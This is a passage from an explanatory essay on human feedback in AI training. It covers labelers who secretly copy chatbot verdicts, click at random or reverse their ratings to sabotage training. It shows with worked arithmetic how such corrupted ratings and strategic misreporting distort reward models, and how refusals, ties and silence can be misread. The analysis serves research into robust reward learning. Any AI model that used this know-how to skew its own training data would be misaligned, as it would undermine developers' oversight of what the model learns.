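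Alice blames the employers. She told New Scientist that companies wanting good data should offer good contracts, instead of paying starvation wages for projects that end without warning. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* reports rates below the national minimum wage at Outlier, a platform that hires people to train AI, including $7 for a worker in Germany. But International Business Times' *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work* mentions reported rates above $50 an hour for some assignments rating ChatGPT conversations. The dismissed contractor whom Cox quotes complained that the work was joyless and did nothing for society, and didn't mention money.

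### How common undisclosed AI use is

These interviews show that the practice exists, but a handful of anonymous workers can't show how common it is. *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West, 2023), an early attempt to measure it, estimated that 33% to 46% of workers on one Mechanical Turk task had used a language model. The researchers paid 44 workers $1 per summary to condense abstracts of medical papers, and expected each summary to take about four minutes. They then trained a classifier to distinguish ChatGPT's summaries from ones people had written for an earlier study.

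The classifier flagged 21 of the 46 summaries at a 50% confidence threshold and 15 at a 98% threshold, so the estimate ranges from 33% to 46%. The sample was small, and the 95% confidence intervals run from 20% to 45% for the lower figure and from 31% to 61% for the upper. The researchers also recorded keystrokes, and the classifier flagged none of the five summaries that workers had typed without pasting anything. They chose the task partly because it was laborious for people and easy for a chatbot, so the estimate is weak evidence about other tasks. It also predates most of the chatbots that workers use now.

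*Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 155 people, mostly in language technology, between August 2025 and March 2026. Of these, 100 had collected written answers from online workers, and 44 of those 100 had observed AI use in their data. The widely quoted 44% is therefore a share of researchers, not of workers, and a researcher who caught one worker out of a thousand counts the same as one who caught hundreds.

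The figure could also be too high or too low. Velutharambath and colleagues point out that researchers who see AI use as a problem were more likely to answer. But some of the 56 who had observed nothing may have missed AI use or never looked for it. Researchers with more than five years' experience reported it more often (60%), which suggests that less experienced ones miss some cases. Nine of the 155 respondents admitted using AI to fill in parts of the survey itself, which the instructions hadn't forbidden.

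The 44 researchers who saw AI use relied on much the same signs as OpenAI's reviewers. Twenty-eight mentioned a writing style typical of AI and 28 mentioned unusually fast completion, while only five used automatic detectors. Nearly all had expected the problem, and about three quarters of those had taken precautions, most often a warning or an attention check. Twenty-five excluded the suspect answers, but six kept them without any special treatment. If a developer keeps such answers in its training data in the same way, its model learns from them as though people had written them.

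A study from Prolific, a company that recruits people for online research, seems to contradict all this. For *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, Andrew Gordon of Prolific and his colleagues recruited 5,200 respondents from ten platforms. They found signs of automated respondents in 11% to 16% of the Mechanical Turk answers and in 1% or less of those on the other platforms. Even the flagged answers looked more like those of old-fashioned bots than of modern chatbots.

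But this study counted AI agents, programs that complete a whole survey without a person. Alice would not have counted as one, because she does the task herself and asks ChatGPT for the answers. Gordon and colleagues did find people using language models to help with their answers, especially on open-ended or difficult questions, at a rate they call consistent with recent work. Velutharambath and colleagues cite one such study, in which 34% of Prolific participants said they had used a language model for open-ended questions. The finding that agents are rare is therefore compatible with widespread cheating by people.

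The finding about agents is disputed. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports that Prolific paid for the study, that two of its authors work there and that a third used to advise the firm. Sean Westwood, a political scientist who had shown that chatbots can complete surveys undetected, declined to take part. He objected that Prolific has a financial stake in the result and hasn't let outsiders examine its detection tool. Prolific sells such checks to its customers with a "100% Human Guarantee", which credits them twice what they paid for any participant the checks flag.

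Gordon defends the tool by saying that it identified all 125 surveys that chatbots completed in a test and wrongly flagged none of the 124 that people completed. This is good evidence that it can detect the five AI systems in the test. It is weaker evidence about agents built to avoid detection, and outsiders can't repeat the test while the tool remains private. The study also used participants with high approval ratings, so it may have missed the worst accounts.

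A rival preprint, *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, found much higher rates. Across seven platforms, between 6% and 41% of participants failed its AI tests, compared with 2.4% of people tested in person. False alarms could therefore account for some of the lowest rate, but not for the highest. The two studies used different tests, which may explain part of the gap.

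Other researchers think the argument about agents distracts from a larger problem. In the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, Litman, who has studied the matter for more than ten years, says the poor answers come mainly from people. Gordon and colleagues agree. They found that differences in quality between platforms mattered several times as much as agents or AI-assisted answers. Slides by DeLuca, whose firm also builds detection tools, show that 18% to 32% of respondents on three survey platforms were problematic or fraudulent. Much of the evidence on both sides therefore comes from companies with products to sell.

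These studies examined surveys and written answers. None counted dishonest clicks among the labelers who compare chatbot answers, and those would be harder to detect. A labeler can show both answers to a chatbot, ask which is better, and click on the one it names. A click has no writing style that could reveal this, so her employer would have to notice her speed or see the chatbot in a screenshot. Undisclosed AI use is an established problem in paid online work, but there is no reliable figure for how common it is in preference data.

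### What random ratings do to a reward model

The damage from random labelers is easier to calculate. Suppose again that 80% of sincere labelers prefer answer A to answer B, which the Bradley-Terry model turns into a reward gap of ln 4, or 1.39. Now suppose 20% of all labelers click at random. The sincere labelers contribute 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 to A's share, and the random ones 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10. The developer sees 74% choosing A, and the gap shrinks to ln(0.74/0.26), or 1.05.

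More generally, if a fraction *ε* of labelers click at random and a share *p* of the sincere ones prefer A, the share the developer sees is

$$p' = (1-\varepsilon)\,p + \frac{\varepsilon}{2}.$$

If *p* is above one half and at least one labeler is sincere, *p′* is also above one half. With enough ratings, random clicking can therefore weaken a majority but not reverse it. A labeler who always clicks the left-hand answer has the same effect if the developer shuffles which answer appears on the left.

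The better answer still wins every comparison, but random raters don't shrink every gap by the same proportion. If 55% of sincere labelers prefer an answer, making 20% of raters random reduces its gap from 0.20 to 0.16, a loss of about a fifth. If 99% prefer it, the gap falls from 4.60 to 2.11, a loss of more than half. The loss is largest where sincere labelers agree most strongly, including cases where one answer is plainly dangerous or absurd.

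The uneven shrinkage can change which model scores higher. Suppose a change to a chatbot slightly improves its answers to 20 questions, so that 55% of people prefer the new answers. On one other question it makes the answer terrible, and 99% prefer the old one. With sincere labelers, the 20 small gains add up to 4.01 and the loss is 4.60, so the change lowers the total reward. If 20% of labelers choose at random, the gains add up to 3.21 and the loss is 2.11. The change now raises the total reward, although the reward model still ranks the two answers correctly on all 21 questions.

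The literal learner makes this mistake because it treats random clicks on the terrible answer as evidence that the answer has some merit. Given the proportion of random raters, a learner could rearrange the formula to recover the true share: (0.74 − 0.10) ÷ 0.8 = 0.80. But it would have to estimate that proportion, which is hard because a sincere labeler with unusual taste can look just like a random one.

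A demonstrator who saves effort can also mislead a learner. Suppose a man has to film himself washing dirty plates, but he uses clean ones and rinses each for two seconds. Viewers see clean plates at the end, and if he chose plates that looked plausible, they can't tell that the plates were clean at the start. A literal learner concludes that a two-second rinse is a good way to wash a plate. A pedagogic learner is even more confident, because it assumes that someone who meant to teach would have scrubbed if scrubbing were necessary.

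### Why copied judgements are worse than random ones

A labeler who copies a chatbot's verdict replaces a human preference with a model's output. Random clicks split evenly between the two answers, but copied verdicts favour whichever answer the chatbot picks. Suppose 80% of people prefer A, but 20% of labelers ask the same chatbot, which always picks B because B is longer. A's share falls to 0.8 × 0.8 = 64%, and the log-odds gap falls to 0.58. If the chatbot always picks A instead, A's share rises to 84% and the gap grows to 1.66, so the learner overestimates how much people agree.

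Unlike random judgements, copied ones can also reverse a majority. If four in five people prefer A, but more than 37.5% of labelers copy a chatbot that always chooses B, fewer than half the labels favor A and the reward model learns that people prefer B. The 2023 estimate for Mechanical Turk spans that threshold, though it concerned written summaries rather than ratings. If the same proportion of labelers copied, hiring more of them would only increase the reward model's confidence in the wrong answer.

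This calculation assumes that the labelers who copy from chatbots all get the same answer. They might not, since they may use different chatbots and word their questions differently, but there is some evidence that chatbot answers resemble each other. Veselovsky and colleagues' classifier recognised ChatGPT's summaries 97% of the time even for abstracts it had never seen, and they took its high accuracy as a sign that the summaries lacked diversity. In the survey by Velutharambath and colleagues, 14 of the 44 researchers who had observed AI use said that high similarity between different workers' answers had revealed it.

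Press reports often connect copied answers with model collapse, the decline of models trained on other models' output. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Gal, 2024) found that indiscriminate training on generated text causes irreversible defects, because rarer kinds of content in the original data disappear. Opinions that few people hold are one such kind. But the warning concerned a future in which models write much of the text on the internet, and a few dishonest labelers wouldn't create those conditions.

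Mark Lee of the University of Birmingham told New Scientist that collapse is a worst case and probably isn't happening in practice. According to HuffPost Greece, he thinks even 10% human data is enough to prevent it. Gulf News' *How AI cannibalism could affect ChatGPT and other AI tools* reports that researchers prevented collapse entirely by adding one real data point to the training. They used models much simpler than a chatbot, so the result may not carry over.

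Neither result helps much with copied ratings. In the example with 20% copying, 80% of the data is human, far more than Lee thinks necessary, and the reward is still wrong after a single round of training. Collapse is a gradual loss of variety over several generations of models, whereas a copied rating does harm immediately because the learner treats it as a fact about what a person prefers.

Developers already use AI models openly for part of the teaching, and nothing is wrong with a model's judgement as such. Veselovsky and colleagues point out that anyone who wanted a chatbot's answers could get them directly, probably for less money. A developer who knows that a rating came from a model can weigh it accordingly or leave it out. When a labeler hides that source, the developer pays for human judgement, receives a model's instead, and may then use it to check whether the model being taught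 agrees with people.

### Ratings meant to make a model worse

A fourth contractor, who had trained models for several companies, told Cox that they either paid no attention and chose at random, or deliberately chose the worst answer to sabotage the training. The contractor had felt guilty about this kind of work at first. International Business Times also quotes the contractor as doubting that it makes much difference, since hundreds of other people rate answers too. This is one anonymous account, so it shows that sabotage happens but not that it is common.

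A saboteur of this kind does more harm than someone who clicks at random. Suppose that 80% of labelers would sincerely prefer A, and that a fifth of all labelers reverse their judgement. The sincere labelers contribute 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 to A's share, and the saboteurs contribute 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. The developer sees 68% choosing A, and the gap falls to ln(0.68/0.32), or 0.75. Random raters would have to make up 40% of the labelers to do the same damage. If more than half of the labelers reversed their judgement, the reward model would score the worse answer higher.

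The contractor's doubt about making a difference is reasonable if all 200 labelers rate the same sort of answers. If one of them reverses her choices, A's share falls from 80% to 79.7%, and the gap from 1.39 to 1.37. But if she is one of only two people who rate answers in a rare language or a specialised branch of medicine, half of the ratings on that subject are reversed, and the reward model learns nothing from their ratings.

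One saboteur can do far more harm as a demonstrator, because a learner may draw a firm conclusion from a single act. In the example of the walk past the grass, a saboteur who crosses forbidden grass leaves both the literal and the pedagogic learner certain that crossing it is permitted. The literal learner also stays certain when it later sees honest people keep to the pavement, because it reasons that people who may walk on the grass often take the pavement anyway.

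Suppose instead that a literal learner allows for 10% of teachers being saboteurs, who cross the grass when it is forbidden and take the pavement when it is permitted. If the grass is permitted, only honest teachers cross it, and they do so half the time, which gives 0.9 × 1/2 = 0.45. If it is forbidden, only saboteurs cross it, which gives 0.10. With even priors, the learner's belief that the grass is permitted after seeing one person cross is

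$$\frac{0.45}{0.45 + 0.10} \approx 0.82.$$

This learner can revise its belief that the grass is permitted. If three other people then take the pavement, that belief falls to 0.51, and a fourth brings it down to 0.39. But the learner also learns a little more slowly from honest teachers. When an honest person crosses permitted grass, its belief rises to 0.82 instead of to certainty, and it reaches 0.95 only after a second person crosses.

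The learner also has to know whether the second walker is a different person. If the same walker crosses twice, its belief falls from 0.82 to 0.69, because an honest walker would have taken the pavement half the time, while a saboteur on forbidden grass would cross every time. A developer who removes the labelers' identities from a dataset therefore removes information the learner could have used to protect itself.

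### Labelers who exaggerate

A labeler may want a good model but disagree with other labelers about what that means. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, studied whether she can get more of what she wants by misreporting her preferences. They distinguish her from an attacker who poisons the feedback to corrupt the model. Other researchers have tried to counter such attacks with training methods that tolerate some manipulated data.

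In their model, each answer has a list of features, such as accuracy and friendliness, and each labeler gives every feature a weight. Her payoff from an answer *a* to a prompt *s* is

$$r_\theta(s,a) = \langle \theta, \phi(s,a) \rangle,$$

where $\phi(s,a)$ is the list of features, θ is her list of weights, and the brackets mean that each feature is multiplied by its weight and the results are added up. She compares pairs of answers, and her choices follow the Bradley-Terry model. A strategic labeler makes the choices that someone with different weights would make. The developer wants the model that gives the labelers the highest average payoff. A training method is strategyproof if no labeler can expect to gain by misreporting, whatever the others report.

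Kleine Buening and colleagues show with a small example that existing methods fail this test. The example has two labelers and two possible answers. Suppose the first labeler cares only about accuracy and the second only about friendliness. Answer A scores 1/2 on both, and answer B scores 3/4 on accuracy and 0 on friendliness. The first labeler pretends to dislike friendliness as much as she likes accuracy, so she reports weights of (1, −1) instead of (1, 0).

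| | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| First labeler's true payoff | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| Second labeler's true payoff | 1/2 | 0 |
| Total if both are honest | 1 | 3/4 |
| First labeler's pretended payoff | 0 | 3/4 |
| Total after the pretence | 1/2 | 3/4 |

If both labelers are honest, the method chooses A. If the first labeler invents a dislike, it chooses B, which raises that labeler's true payoff from 1/2 to 3/4 and lowers the second's from 1/2 to 0. The lie works because the method adds up whatever weights the labelers report, so inventing a dislike gives a labeler more influence over the result.

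Her deception would be hard to see in her clicks, because both she and an honest labeler with her tastes would seem to slightly prefer B. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the honest labeler would choose B over A 56% of the time, and she would choose it 68% of the time.

The example applies to Pessimistic Social Welfare, a method that maximises the labelers' total payoff and makes cautious estimates where data are scarce. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that MaxMin-RLHF, which instead maximises the payoff of the worst-off labeler, isn't strategyproof either. In the same example, the first labeler could manipulate it by pretending to dislike friendliness twice as much as she likes accuracy. Her payoff under A would then appear so low that the method would choose B.

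Ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback, which pools everyone's clicks, has a similar weakness. Siththaranjan and colleagues, cited by Kleine Buening and colleagues, found that it combines preferences as the Borda count does. In a Borda count, voters rank the candidates, and higher ranks earn more points. A voter can therefore help her favourite by ranking its strongest rival last, even if she thinks the rival is second best. A labeler could do the same by rejecting a good rival answer whenever it appears.

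### How much one strategic labeler can do

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that under Pessimistic Social Welfare, a single strategic labeler can, in the worst case, make the model almost worthless to the group. Their proof uses a labeler who strongly disagrees with everyone else and exaggerates a preference about a feature that nobody really cares about.

In an invented example, nine labelers like thorough answers and give thoroughness a weight of 1, while a tenth dislikes them and gives it −1. All ten give emoji a weight of 0. The model can write a thorough answer with no emoji, which scores 1 for thoroughness, or a useless answer with ten emoji, which scores 0 for thoroughness and 10 for emoji. If everyone reports their weights honestly, the thorough answer's total payoff is 9 − 1 = 8 and the emoji answer's is 0. If the tenth labeler falsely reports a weight of 0 for thoroughness and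 1 for emoji, the thorough answer's reported total is 9 and the emoji answer's is 10. The model then learns to write useless answers full of emoji, and the group's true average payoff falls from 0.8 to 0.

To succeed, the tenth labeler must rate enough pairs in which emoji differ, and he must know roughly what the others want, which answers the model could give, and how the developer combines the ratings. A contractor who sees one pair at a time probably knows none of this. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove what a well-informed labeler could do, but they have no data on whether real labelers try it. The possibility seems more serious when the labelers are users or interest groups who care how the model behaves and can coordinate.

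### What the remedy costs

Kleine Buening and colleagues first show that any strategyproof method, meaning one that gives labelers no incentive to misreport their preferences, achieves at most 1/*k* of the best possible average payoff in the worst case, where *k* is the number of labelers. More data doesn't help, because the limit comes from how the method combines preferences, not how well it estimates them.

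The proof treats the labelers as voters and uses the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, a result from voting theory. In the form used here, the theorem implies that any strategyproof voting rule must either always follow the same voter or always choose between the same two options. The first kind of rule does badly when all the other labelers want something else, and the second does badly when both answers are worthless and a third is good.

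They therefore propose a method that is only approximately strategyproof, which they call the Pessimistic Median of MLEs. ("MLE" stands for maximum likelihood estimate, here the weights that make a labeler's choices most probable.) It has four steps:

1. Estimate each labeler's weights separately from her own choices.
2. Work out a range of plausible weights around each estimate.
3. For each feature, take the median of the labelers' weights instead of the average.
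4. Choose the model that does best under the least favourable medians that those ranges allow.

The median limits the effect of exaggeration, because a labeler already above it can't move it by going higher. In the emoji example, nine labelers give emoji a weight of 0 and one claims a weight of 1, so the median is 0 however much he exaggerates. The median for thoroughness is 1, and the model learns to write thorough answers.

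But using the median also means ignoring people who sincerely care more than others. Suppose one labeler in ten is blind and needs answers that work with a screen reader, while the other nine have no opinion. The median weight for this feature is 0, as it was for emoji, whereas an average would include the blind labeler's need. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that the method approaches the best possible result as the numbers of labelers and comparisons grow, but the proof requires the median to approach the average. If one person in ten has a strong need and the rest have none, the median and average remain different however many labelers the developer hires.

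The method also needs a lot of data. If each of *k* labelers makes *n* comparisons and there are *d* features, the limit on what a labeler can gain by lying is proportional to $\sqrt{d/n}$, so halving it takes four times as many comparisons from each labeler. The bound on the group's loss includes a term proportional to $k\sqrt{d/n}$. If the number of labelers doubles, keeping this term the same takes four times as many comparisons from each, or eight times as many in total. These are upper bounds, so the method may do better in practice.

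The comparisons must also cover the whole range of models that could result from a lie, not only the best one. If no labeler compares answers that differ in emoji, the developer can't estimate how much weight anyone gives emoji well enough to limit what a false report about it could achieve.

The guarantee depends on another strong assumption, that the developer can adjust each feature of the model's answers without affecting the others. Otherwise, a labeler can lie about one feature to gain on another, as the first labeler did when she pretended to dislike friendliness to get more accuracy. Real answers often involve such trade-offs, since a thorough answer is usually longer and a cautious one is often less direct. Some researchers have proposed replacing the median with payments that reward honesty, but Kleine Buening and colleagues consider such payments often impractical.

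## What happens when a teacher openly declines to teach?

A labeler who presses "skip" deceives nobody, because the developer can see that a rating is missing, just as the hearer in Grice's example knows that the speaker is declining to say more. But the standard reward model, as Lambert describes it, trains on pairs with one chosen and one rejected answer, and a skip supplies neither. A developer might delete the skip or count it as a tie, and many robots take a supervisor's silence as approval. Each of these can lead the learner to a false conclusion.

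### Which acts count as opting out

If Grice's idea of opting out extends to labelers, it covers someone who skips an item, answers "cannot judge", or refuses on principle to rank two recipes for poison. A demonstrator opts out if he stops halfway through the washing-up and says on camera that he has had enough. Grice thought that people working together normally understand that the work will continue until both sides agree to end it: "You do not just shove off or start doing something else." The demonstrator openly breaks that understanding.

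Answering "cannot judge" is a borderline case of opting out. A labeler who doesn't know enough medicine to compare two answers about drug doses follows the maxim of Quality by saying so, and she may be cooperating as well as she can. She is telling the developer about the limits of her knowledge, whereas a labeler who won't rank poison recipes is objecting to the task.

A tie is an answer, because someone who clicks "equally good" has compared the two responses and reported the result. "Both are bad" is also an answer, although it names no winner. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, model it as a threshold, where the voter rejects both responses if even the better one falls below her standard. Silence is harder to classify. Someone who clicks nothing may approve, disapprove or not be paying attention, and she opts out only if she makes her unwillingness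 clear.

### How often voters pick no winner

Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors compare answers from two unnamed models, has four voting buttons: A is better, B is better, tie, and both are bad. Among about 1.8 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024, Chen and colleagues counted 18.7% as ties and 17.0% as "both are bad". *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) sorted votes only into wins, losses and draws, and found that draws made up roughly 30% to 40% of votes in three datasets from the same site.

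Voters therefore often decline to name a winner, but none of the site's four buttons lets them skip the vote. Every record in the site's log contains a vote, so a visitor who reads both answers and closes the page leaves no trace there. Some rating forms don't even allow a tie, such as the eight-point scale without a midpoint that Anthropic used in its early work.

The meaning of "both are bad" also changes over time. Chen and colleagues followed pairs of models that had not changed and found that the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. In fourteen pairs that voters judged often in both years, the share rose from 15.5% in 2023 to 23.3% in 2024. But the stronger model's share of the decisive votes showed no trend in 2024. The same voters, identified by network address, became harsher over time, which suggests that they became harder to please but didn't change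 their minds about which model was better.

A developer who counts "both are bad" votes as ties would misread this change. Suppose 80% of decisive votes go to one model and there are no other ties. Splitting the "both are bad" votes evenly gives a reward gap of 1.12 at the 2023 rate and 1.00 at the 2024 rate, so the stronger model seems to have lost some of its lead even though neither model has changed.

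### Deleting refusals

Suppose 100 labelers compare two answers, and 40 choose A, 10 choose B and 50 decline. If the developer deletes the 50, A has 80% of the remaining votes and the log-odds gap is 1.39. If he splits them evenly between A and B, A has 65 votes to B's 35 and the gap is 0.62. Either way, the gap doesn't show that half of the labelers declined.

Deletion assumes that the people who declined would have divided in the same way as the people who answered. *Tied Pools and Drawn Games* gives the equivalent arithmetic for players who replay every drawn game until somebody wins. If a player wins a single game with probability *p* and draws with probability *d*, her chance of eventually winning is

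$$p + dp + d^2p + \dots = \frac{p}{1-d}.$$

With *p* = 0.4 and *d* = 0.5, this comes to 0.8, the same share that deletion gives A. *Tied Pools and Drawn Games* (2025) points out that the earlier theory without draws then applies unchanged.

Labelers who refuse may differ from those who don't, so deleting refusals is harder to justify than replaying a chess match to settle it. If all 50 who refused would have chosen A, the true gap is 2.20. If all 50 would have chosen B, it is −0.41, and B is the favourite. The 50 recorded votes can't rule out either. Deletion matters much less when refusals are rare. With 76 votes for A, 19 for B and 5 refusals, the gap must lie between 1.15 and 1.45.

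Deleting the refusals can discard the more important information even if the remaining labels give the right preference. Suppose both answers explain how to poison a neighbour's dog, and A is better written. The 50 labelers who refuse might agree about the writing, but they object to giving either answer. The Bradley-Terry formula determines only the difference between the two rewards, so it can't represent an objection to both. A developer who deletes the refusals therefore trains the model towards the clearer instructions.

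### Counting refusals as ties

Treating a refusal as indifference brings the two rewards closer together. According to Tang and colleagues, Chatbot Arena counts a draw as both a win and a loss. Applied to the 50 refusals, that rule gives A 90 wins to B's 60, and the gap falls to 0.41. This is smaller than the 0.62 from an even split because each refusal counts as a full win for each side instead of half a win.

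Tang and colleagues question whether even a real draw means two models are equally able. They used four rating systems to predict each vote from the votes before it, then repeated the test without updating the ratings after draws. Accuracy improved by 0.5% to 3.0% on average, depending on the system, even though the systems still had to predict draws. Omitting the same number of votes at random made almost no difference. They also had GPT-4.1 grade 3,000 questions for difficulty, and found draws 1.37 times as likely on the easiest ones. The gap between the two models' ratings made little difference to how often they drew.

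These gains are small, and they concern rankings of models, whereas a reward model scores answers. If two models both name the capital of France correctly, the tie is little evidence of which model is more able, but the two answers are equally good. The objection in *Tied Pools and Drawn Games*, that many draws naturally suggest similar strength, is therefore more persuasive for reward models than for leaderboards.

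*Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) keeps this information by using a version of the Bradley-Terry model that gives ties a probability of their own. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) pursues the same aim for a method that trains the language model on preferences without a separate reward model. A standard formula, due to the statisticians Rao and Kupper, adds a number θ of at least 1:

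$$P(\text{A preferred to B}) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + \theta e^{r(B)}}$$

Swapping A and B gives the chance that B wins, and the remaining probability is the chance of a tie. When θ is 1, ties never happen and the formula is the ordinary one. Larger values make ties more common. If the 50 labelers had clicked "equally good", the best fit would be a θ of about 3.67 and a gap of 0.90. That gap is between the results of deleting and splitting.

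That is a sensible way to treat 50 ties, but applying the same formula to 50 refusals would be a mistake, because it would count each refusal as evidence that the answers are close in quality. The labelers who objected to the poison never claimed that. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* also leaves to future work datasets in which people marked the ties themselves, so it provides little evidence about what human labelers mean by a tie.

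### Forms with no way to decline

Now suppose the form has two buttons and the labeler must press one to continue. If the 50 who wanted to decline click at random, the developer receives about 65 votes for A and 35 for B. The gap is again 0.62, but this time he doesn't know that anybody declined. The form has turned an open refusal into a quiet violation, because the labeler submits a rating she doesn't hold and it looks like all the others. If a quiet violation requires an intention to hide, she hasn't committed one, since she would have refused openly if the form had let her. (A labeler who guesses because she lacks evidence faces a clash between maxims.)

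Labelers who object to a task may also leave the project. If they do, later questions about poison go only to people who don't mind answering them, and the reward model is trained only on those people's preferences.

Labelers who earn a fixed fee per item could also use a "skip" button to avoid long items, leaving the developer with ratings mostly on short, easy questions. Asking labelers why they skipped an item would help distinguish those who can't judge it from those who won't and those who are in a hurry. But it would take time, and some labelers would give a false reason.

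### What a learner can infer from a refusal

A refusal can be evidence about the question itself. In the example of the walk past the grass, the learner starts with a probability of 1/2 that the grass is permitted. Suppose it asks someone to demonstrate a walk and she refuses. If she has a sore foot, her refusal has nothing to do with the grass and the probability should stay at 1/2. But suppose teachers refuse 40% of the time when the grass is forbidden, perhaps because they don't want anyone to film them near it, and 10% of the time when it is permitted. The probability should then fall to

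$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.1}{0.5 \times 0.1 + 0.5 \times 0.4} = 0.2.$$

A learner that discards the refusal still assigns probability 1/2 to the grass being permitted. A learner that reads the refusal as indifference between the two routes does worse. It becomes certain that the grass is permitted, because a literal teacher is indifferent only when she may use both routes.

The refusal rates also change what the learner should conclude from people who agree to walk. 90% agree when the grass is permitted and 60% when it is forbidden, so agreeing is itself slight evidence that the grass is permitted. If someone agrees and takes the pavement, the literal learner's probability that the grass is permitted should therefore fall only to 0.45 ÷ (0.45 + 0.60), or 0.43, instead of 1/3. The learner needs both rates to calculate this, and a developer could estimate them only from cases where he already knew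 whether the grass was permitted.

### When silence means approval

Someone who watches a learner and does nothing is harder to interpret than someone who refuses to teach. Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015), in *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback*, asked people online to train a virtual agent by rewarding and punishing its actions. In 125 of 227 training sessions, the trainer usually rewarded correct actions and ignored wrong ones, so silence suggested a mistake. Silence suggested approval in only 6 sessions. Trainers usually responded to both kinds of action in 93 sessions, and rarely responded to either in the other 3.

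Loftin and colleagues turned this into a model of silence. A trainer misjudges an action with probability ε. She stays silent with probability μ₊ if she thinks the action was right and μ₋ if she thinks it was wrong. The chances of silence are then

$$P(\text{silence} \mid \text{right}) = (1-\varepsilon)\mu_+ + \varepsilon\mu_-$$

$$P(\text{silence} \mid \text{wrong}) = \varepsilon\mu_+ + (1-\varepsilon)\mu_-.$$

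Suppose a trainer misjudges one action in ten and prefers to reward, so she stays silent after 10% of the actions she judges right (μ₊ = 0.1) and 90% of those she judges wrong (μ₋ = 0.9). She will then be silent after 18% of right actions and 82% of wrong ones. If the action was equally likely to be right or wrong beforehand, her silence lowers the probability that it was right from 0.5 to 0.18. If she prefers to punish, with the two values swapped, her silence raises that probability from 0.5 to 0.82. Loftin and colleagues built learners that estimate each trainer's habits during training, and these needed less feedback than learners that treated feedback as a number to maximise.

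Teachers can also agree on a meaning for silence in advance. In *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers* (Cederborg, Grover and colleagues, 2015), 26 volunteers watched videos of the game Pac-Man and pressed one key for a correct move and another for a bad one. They were silent 30% of the time on average. After they had judged two videos with no guidance about silence, 13 were told that Pac-Man would take silence to mean it had made no mistake, and the other 13 that it would take silence to mean it could have done better. Both groups then judged mirror images of the same videos.

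The game-playing agent learned less from people who thought silence meant approval. On one board, it averaged 371 points over its training games with their data, 410 with the other group's, 413 with the judgements given without guidance, and 354 with no teacher. The order was the same on the second board. Tiredness is an unlikely explanation, since both groups received their new instructions at the same stage. The wording of those instructions may matter more. Cederborg and colleagues told the first group to press the "correct" key only when sure that Pac-Man had made the best move, which probably discouraged useful praise.

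### Robots that take silence as consent

Silence can be useful if the supervisor is paying attention. *Expert Intervention Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) describes training a model car that a person could take over at any moment. While the person left it alone, the learner labelled its driving "good enough". It labelled the last 15 steps before a takeover as bad and tried to imitate the recovery. The car learned to take a corner without collisions after 311 steps of human control. A method that learned only from the recoveries needed 223 steps, but its final driving was about 60% jerkier. Copying complete demonstrations still hadn't prevented collisions after 1,680 steps.

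Spencer and colleagues told their supervisor to intervene as consistently as possible. In simulation, they found that a supervisor who tolerated too much taught the car very little, and that an inconsistent one limited how well the car could learn to drive.

Ordinary supervisors have other reasons not to intervene. *MILE* (2025) models the decision to intervene as depending on the effort involved and on what the person expects the robot to do next. Someone who watches a robot arm move quickly towards a glass jar may do nothing because she expects it to stop. In *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people supervised a simulated robot on three tasks and tended to intervene when its progress stalled. A robot that progresses steadily but clumsily might therefore receive no correction, and it would stay clumsy if its learning algorithm treated the lack of correction as approval.

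The problem remains even with a perfectly attentive supervisor, because many kinds of behaviour may draw no objection. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026) describes a simulated spacecraft whose supervisor stops it whenever it descends too fast near the ground. The spacecraft can avoid every stop by landing gently or by never approaching the ground, and a learner that only tried to avoid stops learned to stay away. Avoiding stops would guarantee the right behaviour if the supervisor stopped every action that differed from the best one, but few supervisors object that often.

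Pronovost and colleagues therefore penalise the learner for each stop and for departing from its earlier behaviour. This helped most when stops were rare or uninformative, and the spacecraft learned to land. The method relies on the earlier behaviour containing something useful about the task, since the stops alone don't show what the supervisor wants.

### An interrupted lesson

Children seem to treat a lesson differently when the teacher openly breaks it off. Bonawitz, Shafto and colleagues (2011), in *The Double-edged Sword of Pedagogy*, gave 85 children aged four to six a toy with four hidden functions: a squeaker, a light, a music pad and a mirror. In the complete lesson, an experimenter said she would show how the toy worked, pulled out a tube to make it squeak, and then did it again. The interrupted lesson was the same until just after the demonstration, when she said she had to stop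 because she had forgotten to write something down. A third group saw her discover the squeak as if by accident, and a fourth saw no demonstration. Every child then played with the toy alone.

| | Complete lesson | Interrupted lesson | Accident | No demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Children | 25 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Average playing time (seconds) | 119.2 | 179.6 | 132.7 | 205.7 |
| Kinds of action tried | 4.00 | 5.30 | 5.90 | 6.15 |
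| Share of time spent on the squeaker | 68% | 53% | 38% | n/a |
| Other functions found, out of three | 0.72 | 1.30 | 1.20 | 1.15 |

Bonawitz and colleagues explain the result with much the same equations that describe the pedagogic learner. A helpful teacher who knows the toy would show everything it does, so if she finishes the lesson after showing one function, the child can infer that there are no others. If the lesson is interrupted, the child can't tell whether the teacher would have shown more.

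The statistical tests compared the complete lesson with all the other conditions together, so they don't show that the interruption by itself made a difference. The averages suggest that it did, though the children who saw the interrupted lesson still spent more of their time on the squeaker than those who saw the accident. The interruption is also only loosely a case of opting out, because the experimenter claimed she had been called away, not that she was unwilling to teach.

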